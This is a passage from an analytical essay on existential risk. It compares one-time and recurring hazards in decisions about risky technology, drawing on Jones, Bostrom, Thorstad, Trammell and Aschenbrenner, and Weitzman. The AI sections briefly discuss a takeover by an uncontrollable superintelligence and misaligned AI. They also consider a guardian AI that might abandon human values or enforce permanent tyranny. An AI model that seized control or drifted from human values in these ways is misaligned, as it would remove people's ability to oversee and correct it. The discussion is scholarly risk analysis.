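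Each generation in the model considers only its own welfare. But if the disaster were extinction, adding later generations wouldn't change when society should stop, because they would inherit the higher consumption as well as share in the loss. In this existential version, which Jones's 2010 draft discusses, a society that keeps growing eventually suffers a catastrophe with probability one, but it can go on forever if it stops in time.

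Someone who maximizes expected value might still prefer the path on which catastrophe is certain. With a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant term in the utility function, each round multiplies expected well-being by 0.99 × √1.25, or about 1.11. As in the earlier case, exponential growth outpaces a constant risk but runs into physical limits.

Without a policy response, Jones's model is the case where ζ equals 1. The total risk depends on how far society develops the technology before stopping, not on how quickly it does so. Stopping works so well in this model because past inventions are harmless. A generation that gives up research keeps all their benefits and faces no further danger.

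### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) instead compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back ("We can invent but we cannot un-invent"), so earlier discoveries can remain dangerous.

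Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Bostrom's urn as an example of transition risk, since the danger comes from drawing a ball. This description fits only some of Bostrom's cases. In one, a physics experiment unexpectedly turns ordinary matter into a strange form that consumes the planet. Bostrom considers the chance of this negligible, but it would be a pure transition risk, because the disaster would happen at the moment of discovery and a safe result would end the danger.

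In most of Bostrom's other cases, the danger continues after the discovery. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The discovery itself would have harmed nobody, but people would then have faced the danger of living in a world where millions could destroy a city and a few of them wanted to. Bostrom describes this as a vulnerability that begins with the discovery and is permanent unless people find an affordable protection or lose the ability to make the weapon.

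In these cases, civilization transitions into a more dangerous state, and stopping all further research would not help. It could even do harm by preventing people from inventing the protection.

### When dangerous steps keep coming

An endless series of one-time risks acts like a standing hazard, as in the earlier case of repeated filters. If dangerous steps arrive k times a century on average, and each has a probability p of ending civilization, then fatal steps arrive at an average rate of kp per century. If the steps come at random times, the standing hazard is exactly kp per century.

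If k steps come at regular intervals over a century and each carries a risk p, the chance of surviving the century is (1 − p)^k, which corresponds to a hazard of −k × ln(1 − p). This is slightly higher than kp, the hazard when steps come at random, but the difference is negligible when p is small. For ten steps a century with a risk of 1 percent each, the hazard is 0.1005 instead of 0.1.

If the technology that makes each century ten times better took a single step, a risk of up to 90 percent would be acceptable. If similar steps followed once a century forever and brought no further improvement, the acceptable risk would be only about 0.9 percent per step. With ten steps a century, it would be about 0.09 percent per step.

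The one-time model is therefore right only if the technology is the last dangerous step or makes the later ones safe. The later steps can carry some risk if that risk falls fast enough. If the first step has a 10 percent risk and each later step has half the risk of the one before, the infinite series carries a total risk of about 19 percent and can be treated as a single gamble. If the risks instead fall as 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, their sum is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain, although civilization would have a 47 percent chance of surviving the first 1,000 steps.

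The decision also depends on whether forgoing the technology would prevent later dangerous inventions. Suppose that these arrive at random, on average once a century, and that each carries a 1 percent risk. This adds 0.01 per century to the hazard of any path that faces them. The table gives the break-even risk for the first step, adopting the technology, if it makes each century ten times better and all other dangers amount to 0.001 per century.

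| Which path faces the later steps | Hazard without the technology | Hazard with it | p* for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Both | 0.011 | 0.011 | 90% |
| Only the technology path | 0.001 | 0.011 | −10% |
| Only the restrained path | 0.011 | 0.001 | 99.1% |

If the later steps would come anyway, they give no reason to forgo this technology. If adopting the technology brings them about, adopting it is a mistake even when the first step is perfectly safe. If the technology prevents them or makes them harmless, almost any risk short of certain catastrophe is acceptable by this calculation.

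People can therefore agree on every individual risk and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether a technology enables further dangers or protects against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about complete stagnation does not settle this disagreement, because people who forgo one technology can usually still develop others.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons carried both kinds of danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before seen on Earth and might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the Trinity test confirmed this in 1945. The risk that the first explosion would destroy the world was a one-time risk that ended within moments.

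Bostrom questions how much confidence such calculations deserved. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two main lithium isotopes would not contribute. Fallout from the larger explosion poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A similar mistake about atmospheric ignition could have ended human history. The test also shows that building the technology took more than one step, since a new design could bring new physical uncertainties.

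Surviving these tests did not make nuclear weapons safe. US and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Historians have since uncovered many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though they still dispute how close. In a 2010 draft, Jones quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even." A nuclear war need not be an existential catastrophe, so his figure can't simply be used as p or d in the formulas.

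Even a small standing hazard would eventually have mattered more than a substantial one-time risk at the Trinity test. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. An existential hazard from nuclear weapons of only about 0.012 percent a year would have added up to the same 1 percent by 2026. An analyst in 1945 who considered only the first explosion would have missed that later danger.

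The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weak evidence that the danger is over. If the chance of war were a constant 1 percent a year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for 81 years.

The nuclear hazard has changed over time, however. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could reliably retaliate after an attack, partly because submarines carrying nuclear missiles were hard to find. Nuclear strategists widely believe that this made a first strike less tempting. A technology that made submarines easy to track could reverse the improvement. Bostrom also suggests discouraging research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because it could make bombs easier to produce and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate. The hazard from one invention thus depends partly on later inventions, which a constant d leaves out.

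### Artificial intelligence

People disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligent AI, would drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions would weaken society until some further event caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Kasirzadeh's examples of these disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers.

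The decisive hypothesis only partly corresponds to a one-time risk, and the accumulative one to a standing hazard, because Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, whereas the choice of formula depends on when civilization is exposed to it. A sudden takeover could be possible in any year in which powerful AI exists, just as a nuclear war could be over in a day but has been possible for decades. Treating decisive AI risk as a one-time risk therefore requires assuming, as Bostrom's comparison with surgery does, that the danger ends with a successful launch.

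A decisive catastrophe could also come at any of several stages as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI treated AI development as a series of steps in November 2026, when it proposed that AI companies agree on successive capability limits and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). For the technology in the worked case, ten steps in quick succession could each carry a risk of about 21 percent if the danger ended with the tenth. If companies took one step every year forever, each could carry a risk of only about 0.009 percent.

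On the accumulative hypothesis, stopping development would not be enough. If companies trained no new models but people kept using the existing ones, disinformation and surveillance could continue to weaken institutions. A war or pandemic that a healthy society could survive might then destroy one that AI had weakened. In the formulas, this part of the danger would appear as a higher h1, which someone who counted only catastrophes that AI causes directly would underestimate.

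A constant standing hazard doesn't describe this process well either, because the damage builds up. Kasirzadeh gives no formula, but a simple model is a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily. Suppose AI makes each century ten times better and its hazard rises by 0.001 every century, on top of a background hazard of 0.001. AI's risk in the first century is only about 0.05 percent, far below the 0.9 percent per century that would be acceptable if the risk stayed constant. But civilization would last about 39 centuries on average, so adopting AI would be worth about 390v0, compared with 1,000v0 for forgoing it.

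The result would be different if society repaired the damage as quickly as AI caused it, because the hazard would then level off. If the hazard instead keeps rising indefinitely, forgoing AI is better whenever the increase is more than about 0.00014 per century. At that rate, the risk in the first century is less than one in ten thousand.

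## Are there good reasons to expect the risk to fall?

A technology with a 20 percent risk in its first century can be worth adopting if the danger ends soon enough. Writers on the time of perils have given several reasons to expect the danger to end: people might become wiser or richer, settle other planets, invent better protection, or build an AI that guards against all other dangers.

Whatever the reason for the fall in risk, it has to be large for adopting to break even. In the earlier example, where the technology makes each century ten times better and h0 is 0.001 per century, the total hazard starts at 0.224 per century. The table shows how far it would have to drop.

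| How long the danger lasts | Highest acceptable hazard afterward | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.0081 | 28-fold |
| 5 centuries | 0.0034 | 67-fold |
| 10 centuries | 0.0011 | 200-fold |

Thorstad asks for a large fall in risk because his opponents claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. A fall from 20 percent per century to 0.01 percent, the lowest level in his table, is a 2,000-fold reduction. An argument too weak to support his opponents' claim could still be strong enough to justify adopting a technology.

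Wiser institutions could lower the risk with or without the technology. Wealth, better protection and a guardian AI all depend on further technological progress, but they favor adoption only if forgoing this particular technology would mean losing them.

### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought people had become powerful much faster than they had become wise, and that a species that kept gaining only power would destroy itself. Ord, who quotes him, describes humanity as a single agent in its infancy that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Individuals would not have to change much, since a group can be more patient than its members. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests more cautiously that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

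Thorstad objects that none of them explains why wisdom should increase dramatically, or how that would reduce the risk so much. He considers two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. A unified humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas each country now cares mainly about its own. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. Some governments have tried to become more patient by appointing commissioners to protect future generations, and such reforms help. Thorstad doubts that they could go far enough, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

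The objection that the mechanism is missing seems right. The twentyfold limit is less convincing, because it is based only on how much decision-makers care about the future. Unity would also remove some dangers directly. For example, a common authority would make nuclear war less likely even if nobody cared more about the future.

If civilizations grew wiser with age, older ones should have been less likely to collapse. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reports that agrarian civilizations followed a "Type II" survivorship pattern, in which the chance of collapse does not depend on age. This is only weak evidence against Ord, since those civilizations couldn't have ended humanity and had little reason to learn how to avoid doing so.

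### Wealth and the existential risk Kuznets curve

The "environmental Kuznets curve" is a pattern in which pollution rises with income and then falls as people become rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the annual rate of existential risk could follow the same path.

Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

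δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ is a constant. In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology has doubled can therefore keep its old level of consumption and face half the hazard. This is possible only because β is larger than α. If it were not, people could never make themselves safe without giving up nearly all consumption, which would destroy civilization in another way.

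Whether people buy that safety depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion from the discussion of Jones's models. If γ is 1.5, giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces well-being only a tenth as much in a society a hundred times richer. A planner who chooses well keeps cutting consumption until the well-being lost from a further small cut equals the expected gain from the added safety. That gain is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilization.

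As people get richer, three outcomes are possible:

| Curvature of utility | Cost of giving up 1 percent of consumption | Value of civilization | Hazard rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 | Shrinks toward zero | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially |
| γ equal to 1 | Stays the same | Grows steadily | Falls as 1/t |
| γ below 1 | Grows | Grows at the same rate | Settles at a constant level |

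The cumulative risk is finite only in the top row, so civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several macroeconomic studies that support a value above 1. The same curvature makes wealth a poor reason to take a one-time risk, as it did in Jones's tables, so people who would benefit from this route to safety should be reluctant to take such a risk to become richer.

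In the illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. The first year stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and rises to a peak of roughly 0.18 percent around 2050. If that peak rate lasted a century, the chance of catastrophe would be about 16 percent, close to Ord's one in six. Instead the hazard declines after the peak, and the chance of never having a man-made existential catastrophe from now on is about 65 percent.

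Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants in the hazard formula so that today's hazard would match Stern's estimate and the peak would be easy to see on a graph, so this figure is not a forecast. In their model, the planner also makes no sacrifices for safety until the hazard peaks. They call this potentially unappealing, and note Ord's estimate that the world was already spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020. A small change to the formula would let safety spending begin while the hazard was still rising, without affecting the long run.

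The fall is also slow. By the paper's formulas, the hazard eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year. Five centuries after the peak, it would be about 2 percent per century, and it would take about eighteen centuries to reach 0.01 percent per century. Three centuries after the peak, people would be consuming less than 3 percent of what they could, though still roughly sixteen times as much as today.

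The hazard also stops falling if technology stops growing. If technology stagnated five centuries after the peak, the hazard would stay near 2 percent per century, and civilization could expect to last only about fifty more centuries. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be above 5 in the illustration for civilization to have a chance of lasting forever. Cubic growth, which Sittler considers the best we can hope for in the long run, would not be enough.

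### Thorstad's objections and the 2024 model

Thorstad calls the economic argument probably the best one for a time of perils, but he was responding to a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. In the draft's model, some workers make consumer goods, which raises the hazard, and others produce safety, which lowers it.

*High risk, low reward* raises three problems. The first is that consumption drives the risk in the draft. That is true of climate change, but most people who fear a catastrophe this century worry about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from technology itself. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula would be a substantial change, because technology also helps produce safety, so the draft's proofs might no longer hold.

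Extra work on safety may also fail to reduce the risk. No amount of labor would stop a large asteroid with current technology. Developing a way to deflect asteroids could increase the risk, because people using it for mining or as a weapon might send one toward the Earth.

Finally, the draft assumes that society divides its resources optimally. But safety is a global public good, so each country receives only part of the benefit of its own spending and would rather let others pay. Short election cycles make this underinvestment worse.

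In a footnote to the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They have a good answer to the first problem, because the hazard now rises directly with technology unless people respond. The curve still appears even if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them, provided that β exceeds α + ζ, where ζ again measures how strongly the hazard depends on the speed of development.

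Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, in other words, that a rich enough society can always buy more safety than new technology takes away. They need this assumption to conclude that long-run survival is possible, but they don't provide evidence that it holds for pathogens or AI. Thorstad wrote in a forum comment that anyone who expects the hazard to decline has to justify that expectation, since technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly.

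They answer only part of the third problem. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner does not have to care much about the distant future. But it still requires a planner who acts for the whole world, and according to the paper, bad enough policy could reduce or reverse its conclusions.

If the world in the illustration consisted of twenty equal countries, and each counted only the harm to its own people when deciding how much to spend on safety, they would start making sacrifices more than a century later. The hazard would peak at about 1.5 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the chance of surviving forever would be roughly 2 percent instead of 65 percent.

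This result supports Thorstad's doubts about the economic argument, but it weakens his argument about unity. He dismissed a twentyfold increase in the importance of safety as far too small, yet in this model it accounts for most of the change from near-certain catastrophe to probable survival.

### Settling space

Sagan concluded that every surviving civilization has to become spacefaring, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. If people lived on many planets, a disaster on one would leave the others intact.

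Thorstad replies that settling other planets protects mainly against natural disasters. An asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption is very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Eliminating natural risk would reduce the total by less than a thousandth. Ord puts the risk from climate change, which settlements might also survive, at one in 1,000. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach Mars too, and so could people determined to spread a lethal pathogen.

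The greater distances between stars would help more. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilization spread over many light-years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this, but expects spreading that far to take many millennia, which is too long to help if the risk is 20 percent per century.

Several people challenged Thorstad in the discussion of his forum post about the paper. One suggested that the number of self-sufficient settlements could double every century, giving about a million after twenty centuries, and that asteroids and artificial habitats could serve as well as planets. Thorstad thought this was too fast, since the nearest star is more than four light-years away. The commenter answered that about ten settlements might be enough to make the risks negligible, except for deliberate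 attacks on all of them. A pandemic, for example, would have trouble reaching Mars before people there heard about it, and would then have to spread through habitats full of airlocks.

The disagreement is about how many dangers would strike every settlement at once. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20 percent risk per century, the chance of losing all of them in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if one of those twenty percentage points came from dangers that could reach everyone, the chance of losing them all could not fall below 1 percent per century, however many settlements there were. Even if the period of high risk lasted only one century, a 1 percent risk per century afterward would be slightly above the limit for the technology in the first table.

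Settlement could also create new dangers. Another participant thought it unclear whether the overall risk would rise or fall, because it is probably easier to send weapons across astronomical distances than to build trust across them.

### Protective technology

Pablo, who created the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the time of perils, quotes a list by Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. He expects the following developments to bring it down together:

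- Wealth and technology protect people from all natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Space settlements limit the damage from local disasters.
- Aligned AI, which shares human goals, blocks misaligned AI and many other threats.
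- Advanced technology makes policies stable. The same AI systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

This is more specific than an appeal to wisdom, and it covers engineered pathogens and AI, which Ord considers far more dangerous than asteroids. But it is a list of predictions with little argument for each. Progress in biology makes it cheaper to build pathogens as well as to detect them, and nothing in the list shows that the gains in detection will outweigh the added danger. The hazards from different sources also add up, so a single danger without a good defense could keep the total high even if every other protection worked.

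In reply to a similar suggestion, Thorstad argued that people will invent other destructive technologies after today's. The risk might fall by four orders of magnitude and then rise again from time to time. As in the earlier case of repeated filters, a 20 percent danger every ten centuries would be enough to make forgoing the technology the better choice.

Another commenter found it odd to treat a 2,000-fold reduction as implausible, because engineers routinely achieve larger ones in airplanes, rockets and computers. These examples show that such a large reduction is possible. But engineers made airplanes safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterward. A pathogen's designer might also try to evade the defenses, a problem aircraft engineers rarely face.

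Shulman's last item, a system that could enforce a policy for billions of years, would deal with flare-ups in risk because it could ban dangerous new inventions. But it could also enforce a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, so it would have to be good from the start.

### AI as a guardian

Many people expect AI to end the time of perils. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote to his paper because he considers the questions it raises too difficult to address in one paper. In his forum post, he claimed only that the arguments that don't rely on AI were too weak. One reader replied that he had refuted only a few of the possible arguments. The reader suggested, for example, that people might organize themselves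 in new ways that reliably correct political errors, but thought such systems were still far out of reach.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that people who accept his other criticisms often reply that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it will quickly become intelligent enough to remove all other risks. In his view, this depends on the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of humans. Anyone who gives up that hypothesis has to explain how else AI would become able to remove those risks. Thorstad has written a paper against the hypothesis and is working on a book, *Beyond Longtermism*. He acknowledged that researchers at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy have tried to build models that support accelerating growth.

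His challenge is fair, but a guardian could do without accelerating growth as long as it became able to prevent catastrophes before one happened. In the running example, civilization could wait five centuries for a guardian that cut the hazard 67-fold. Speed matters more if the present danger is much higher than 20 percent per century, because few civilizations would then last that long.

The guardian also has to stay trustworthy. A commenter on Thorstad's post argued that an AI that doesn't kill everyone immediately might still abandon human values at some point over millions of years, or fail to cooperate with AIs in distant settlements whose values differ from its own. This is close to Yampolskiy's point about a safety machine that must never fail. If this is right, the guardian replaces the old hazards with the risk of its own failure, and the decision depends on whether that risk is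 smaller.

Others in the discussion were more hopeful. One thought that any AI able to wipe out people on several planets would, if it were aligned, also be able to protect them. Another saw AI as a danger that comes only once. If the first superhuman AI left humanity alive, a second would find it hard to wipe humanity out, because the first would have a head start and could presumably match it. That would make AI fully a transition risk, but it assumes that the first AI wants to stop the second.

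Another participant cited Holden Karnofsky, who has written that if AI automates science this century, there is at least a 25 percent chance that some highly stable civilization will then fill the galaxy for billions of years. His estimate includes civilizations run by misaligned AI, so it is not evidence that humans would be safe.

### Is a later fall surprising?

Thorstad also thinks that a time of perils has a low prior probability. According to the hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few things in nature behave like that. He wrote that without special reasons to expect such a path, people would probably give it a chance of less than one in a million.

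A commenter replied that the most surprising part is the claim that the risk is high now. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 1 percent in each, the chance of surviving them all would be less than one in ten trillion. Unless people have been extraordinarily lucky, the risk was very low for most of history. Anyone who accepts that it is now around 20 percent has already accepted an enormous change. The two main possibilities are then that the risk stays high or that it goes back down. The commenter saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high, and would want strong evidence before putting the chance of a fall below 10 percent.

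The commenter also compared the risk with those individuals face. A dangerous infection or coming under gunfire sharply raises a person's risk of death, but the risk usually falls again if they survive. Hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of dying in each of many successive periods.

There are two good answers to this. First, the time of perils matters only if the risk falls soon, falls very far and stays low, and that is only part of the second possibility, that the risk goes back down. Second, as another participant pointed out, a steady upward trend, rare sudden jumps or long oscillations would all tend to leave the risk high for a long time. The original commenter conceded having overlooked oscillations, and allowed that a low starting probability might be reasonable, though nowhere near as low as one in 100,000.

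The second answer is that technology differs greatly from an infection. A patient's risk falls because the body defeats the infection or the infection goes away, whereas the knowledge of how to build a bomb or a pathogen remains. Humanity's long survival shows that nature is fairly safe, but we can infer little from it about a world that contains these inventions.

A related argument uses future survival as evidence. Suppose the risk is constant and equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent per century. The average is then about 10 percent. If civilization survives another ten centuries, the higher risk becomes much less likely to be the true one, and the average falls to about 2 percent. A forecaster should therefore expect later centuries to look safer to the people who reach them. But the actual risk stays the same in both cases, so this kind of fall doesn't improve the chance of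 reaching those centuries.

These exchanges leave the burden of proof more evenly shared than Thorstad suggests. We can't dismiss a time of perils just because its starting probability is low, or establish one just from humanity's past safety. One can also avoid the question by denying that the present risk is high, as Thorstad does. He told Into AI Safety that he thinks the risk is a lot lower than most people in the debate believe.

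### How much depends on the assumed shape of the hazard

There is little direct evidence on whether the risk will fall. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so its likelihood is deeply uncertain.

In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez measured how much a modeler's assumptions affect the answer to a question he calls deliberately ill-posed: how likely is civilization to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years? He compared three models of the hazard. The first is a time of perils. In the second, civilization moves at random between several states and faces competing risks of collapse. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capabilities and the quality of governance develop together.

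He based the natural risk on the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. For the other risks, he started with a range of plausible rates and adjusted them to fit the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median chance of collapse was about 1 percent in a case where people have aligned AI, and about 49 percent in one version of the third structure. This gap is wider than the uncertainty within any single model, and almost all of it comes from the choice of structure.

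The forecasts could not narrow the range much, since they stop at 2100. They also concern extinction, while the models concern collapse, and Sepulveda-Jimenez found that the data could not determine how the two are related. He concludes that any single figure for risk over such a long period mainly reflects the modeler's assumptions. His own range also depends on his assumptions, since three other model structures could give a wider or narrower one.

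Whether the chance of collapse over ten centuries is 1 percent or 49 percent makes a large difference to the choice between adopting a technology and forgoing it. Spread evenly, the first is a hazard of 0.001 per century and the second is about 0.067. If those rates continued, civilization could expect to last 1,000 more centuries in the first case and about 15 in the second.

Models of recoverable disasters show a similar spread. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years in which civilization can collapse and recover. Civilization was technologically active for between 38 and 100 percent of its lifespan, depending on the governance, pressure on resources and hazards in each future. How fast people used up resources and how much of civilization recovered after a collapse had the most consistent effect.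 Blanco and colleagues suggest that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing existential hazards. None of the main arguments for a time of perils considers this possibility.

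## What should one do without knowing which model is right?

The evidence about future risk is too limited to show whether a new technology's danger would end. People may therefore have to choose while giving some credence, or subjective probability, to both models.

The technology in the earlier example carries a 20 percent risk in its first century and makes each century ten times better. Adopting it is worth about 8,000v0 if the danger comes once and about 45v0 if it recurs every century, while forgoing it is worth 1,000v0. Someone who thinks the two models equally likely should value adoption at the average, about 4,000v0, and adopt. A credence of just over 12 percent in the one-time model would be enough to favor adoption.

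Averaging the hazard rates would give the wrong answer. After the first century, the technology adds either 0.223 per century to the hazard rate or nothing, which is 0.112 on average. A civilization that faced that average would have a future worth about 80v0 and should have forgone the technology. But the added hazard is not 0.112 under either model. There is an even chance of a very long future, and the equal chance of a short one can't offset its value.

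The two methods differ so much because the length of the future is 1/h. Lowering the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 adds five centuries, while lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 500 centuries. Nearly all the expected value therefore comes from cases where the hazard is very low.

### How small a credence can decide the matter

Let q be the credence that the technology's danger comes only once and that civilization is safe afterward. R is again the value of success divided by the value of forgoing. If we cautiously give the technology path no value when this model is wrong, adopting is worth q(1 − p)R times as much as forgoing. The break-even probability is then

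p* = 1 − 1/(qR).

Suppose the safe future is worth a million times as much as the restrained path. This would be true if the technology made each century ten times better and cut the hazard per century from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million. A credence of 1 percent then gives a p* of 99.99 percent.

| Credence q | p* if R = 10 | p* if R = 10,000 | p* if R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.98% | 99.9998% |
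| 10% | 0 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1% | below zero | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | below zero | 0 | 99% |

Uncertainty about which model is right matters a great deal if success would make the future only ten times more valuable. If success would make it a million times more valuable, someone who maximizes expected value should accept almost any one-time risk, even if they are 99 percent sure that the danger never ends.

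### Weitzman's result on uncertain discount rates

Economics has a close parallel. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asks how to value costs and benefits centuries ahead, such as those of climate policy, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply by then. His main point is that we should average the discount factors, not the rates, over the possible scenarios. The discount factor is the weight, e^(−st), that a rate s gives to a dollar t years ahead.

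For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent a year. At the average rate of 3 percent, a dollar in 500 years is worth 0.00003 cents today. Averaging the two discount factors instead gives about a third of a cent, or 11,000 times as much. Practically all of that comes from the 1 percent scenario, because at 5 percent the dollar is worth almost nothing. Weitzman proves that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible one as the time horizon grows, however improbable that rate is.

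The same proof works for hazard rates, with the chance of survival, e^(−ht), in place of the discount factor. Suppose we are 99 percent confident in a permanent hazard of 0.223 per century and give the remaining 1 percent to a hazard of 0.001. The low hazard accounts for more than half of the total chance of survival after about 21 centuries, and for nearly all of it after 50.

Carl Shulman used this result in the forum comment that contains his list of protections, *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022). He was answering a post that discounted the future at a fixed rate to allow for extinction. He thinks civilization is more than 50 percent likely to reach a very safe state, where he would put the risk at around one in a million per century. A 50 percent chance of reaching that state is worth 500,000 expected centuries, and even a 1 percent chance would be worth 10,000.

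Economists have disputed Weitzman's rule. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging a project's value at a future date, instead of its value today, makes the effective rate rise toward the highest possible rate, the opposite of Weitzman's result. Most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. The puzzle doesn't arise for hazard rates, because the rules of probability require us to average the chances of survival.

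Two of Weitzman's qualifications do carry over. First, he notes that a rate known for the near future still shrinks everything that comes later. Similarly, if every scenario begins with ten centuries at a 20 percent risk per century, civilization has only an 11 percent chance of reaching the point where the scenarios differ. Second, his result requires low rates to persist. A safe state that breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per century lasts only 100 centuries on average, however low the risk is while it lasts, so a credence in temporary safety is worth far less than the same credence in lasting safety.

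How people spread their credence over the possible hazard rates also matters. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them, such as an animal's stored food. If the hazard rate is uncertain, with an exponential distribution of mean k, the chance of survival to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 0.2 per century, civilization would have a 4.8 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries, compared with about one in 500 million if the rate were known to be 0.2.

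The expected lifetime under this distribution is infinite, because some of the possible hazards are arbitrarily close to zero. But adding a background hazard of 0.001 cuts it to about 24 centuries. A technology that made life ten times better would then be worth about 240v0, so forgoing it would be better. The distribution gives only a 0.5 percent chance that the technology's own hazard is below 0.001. Being very unsure about the hazard therefore justifies adoption only if one also gives real credence to the hazard being close to zero.

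### When forgoing could also lead to safety

The comparison so far includes uncertainty only on the technology path and holds the restrained path at 1,000 centuries, which biases it against forgoing the technology. A civilization without the technology might also become wiser, settle other planets or find other protection, and a small chance of lasting safety would be worth as much to it as to a civilization with the technology.

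Let r be the chance that the restrained path becomes equally safe. (In Thorstad's formulas, r was the risk per century.) If a safe civilization lasts L centuries on average, forgoing is worth about r × v0 × L and adopting is worth about q(1 − p) × v1 × L. The length of the future cancels, and

p* ≈ 1 − (r v0)/(q v1).

The formula leaves out futures that never become safe. This makes little difference as long as L is so large that nearly all of each path's value comes from the chance of reaching safety.

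| Chance of safety without the technology (r) | Chance of safety with it, if civilization survives adoption (q) | p* if life is equally good | p* if the technology makes life ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | −400% | 50% |

If life is equally good on both paths, someone with the credences in the top row should accept a one-time risk of up to 90 percent, while someone with the credences in the bottom row should forgo the technology even if adopting it carries no one-time risk.

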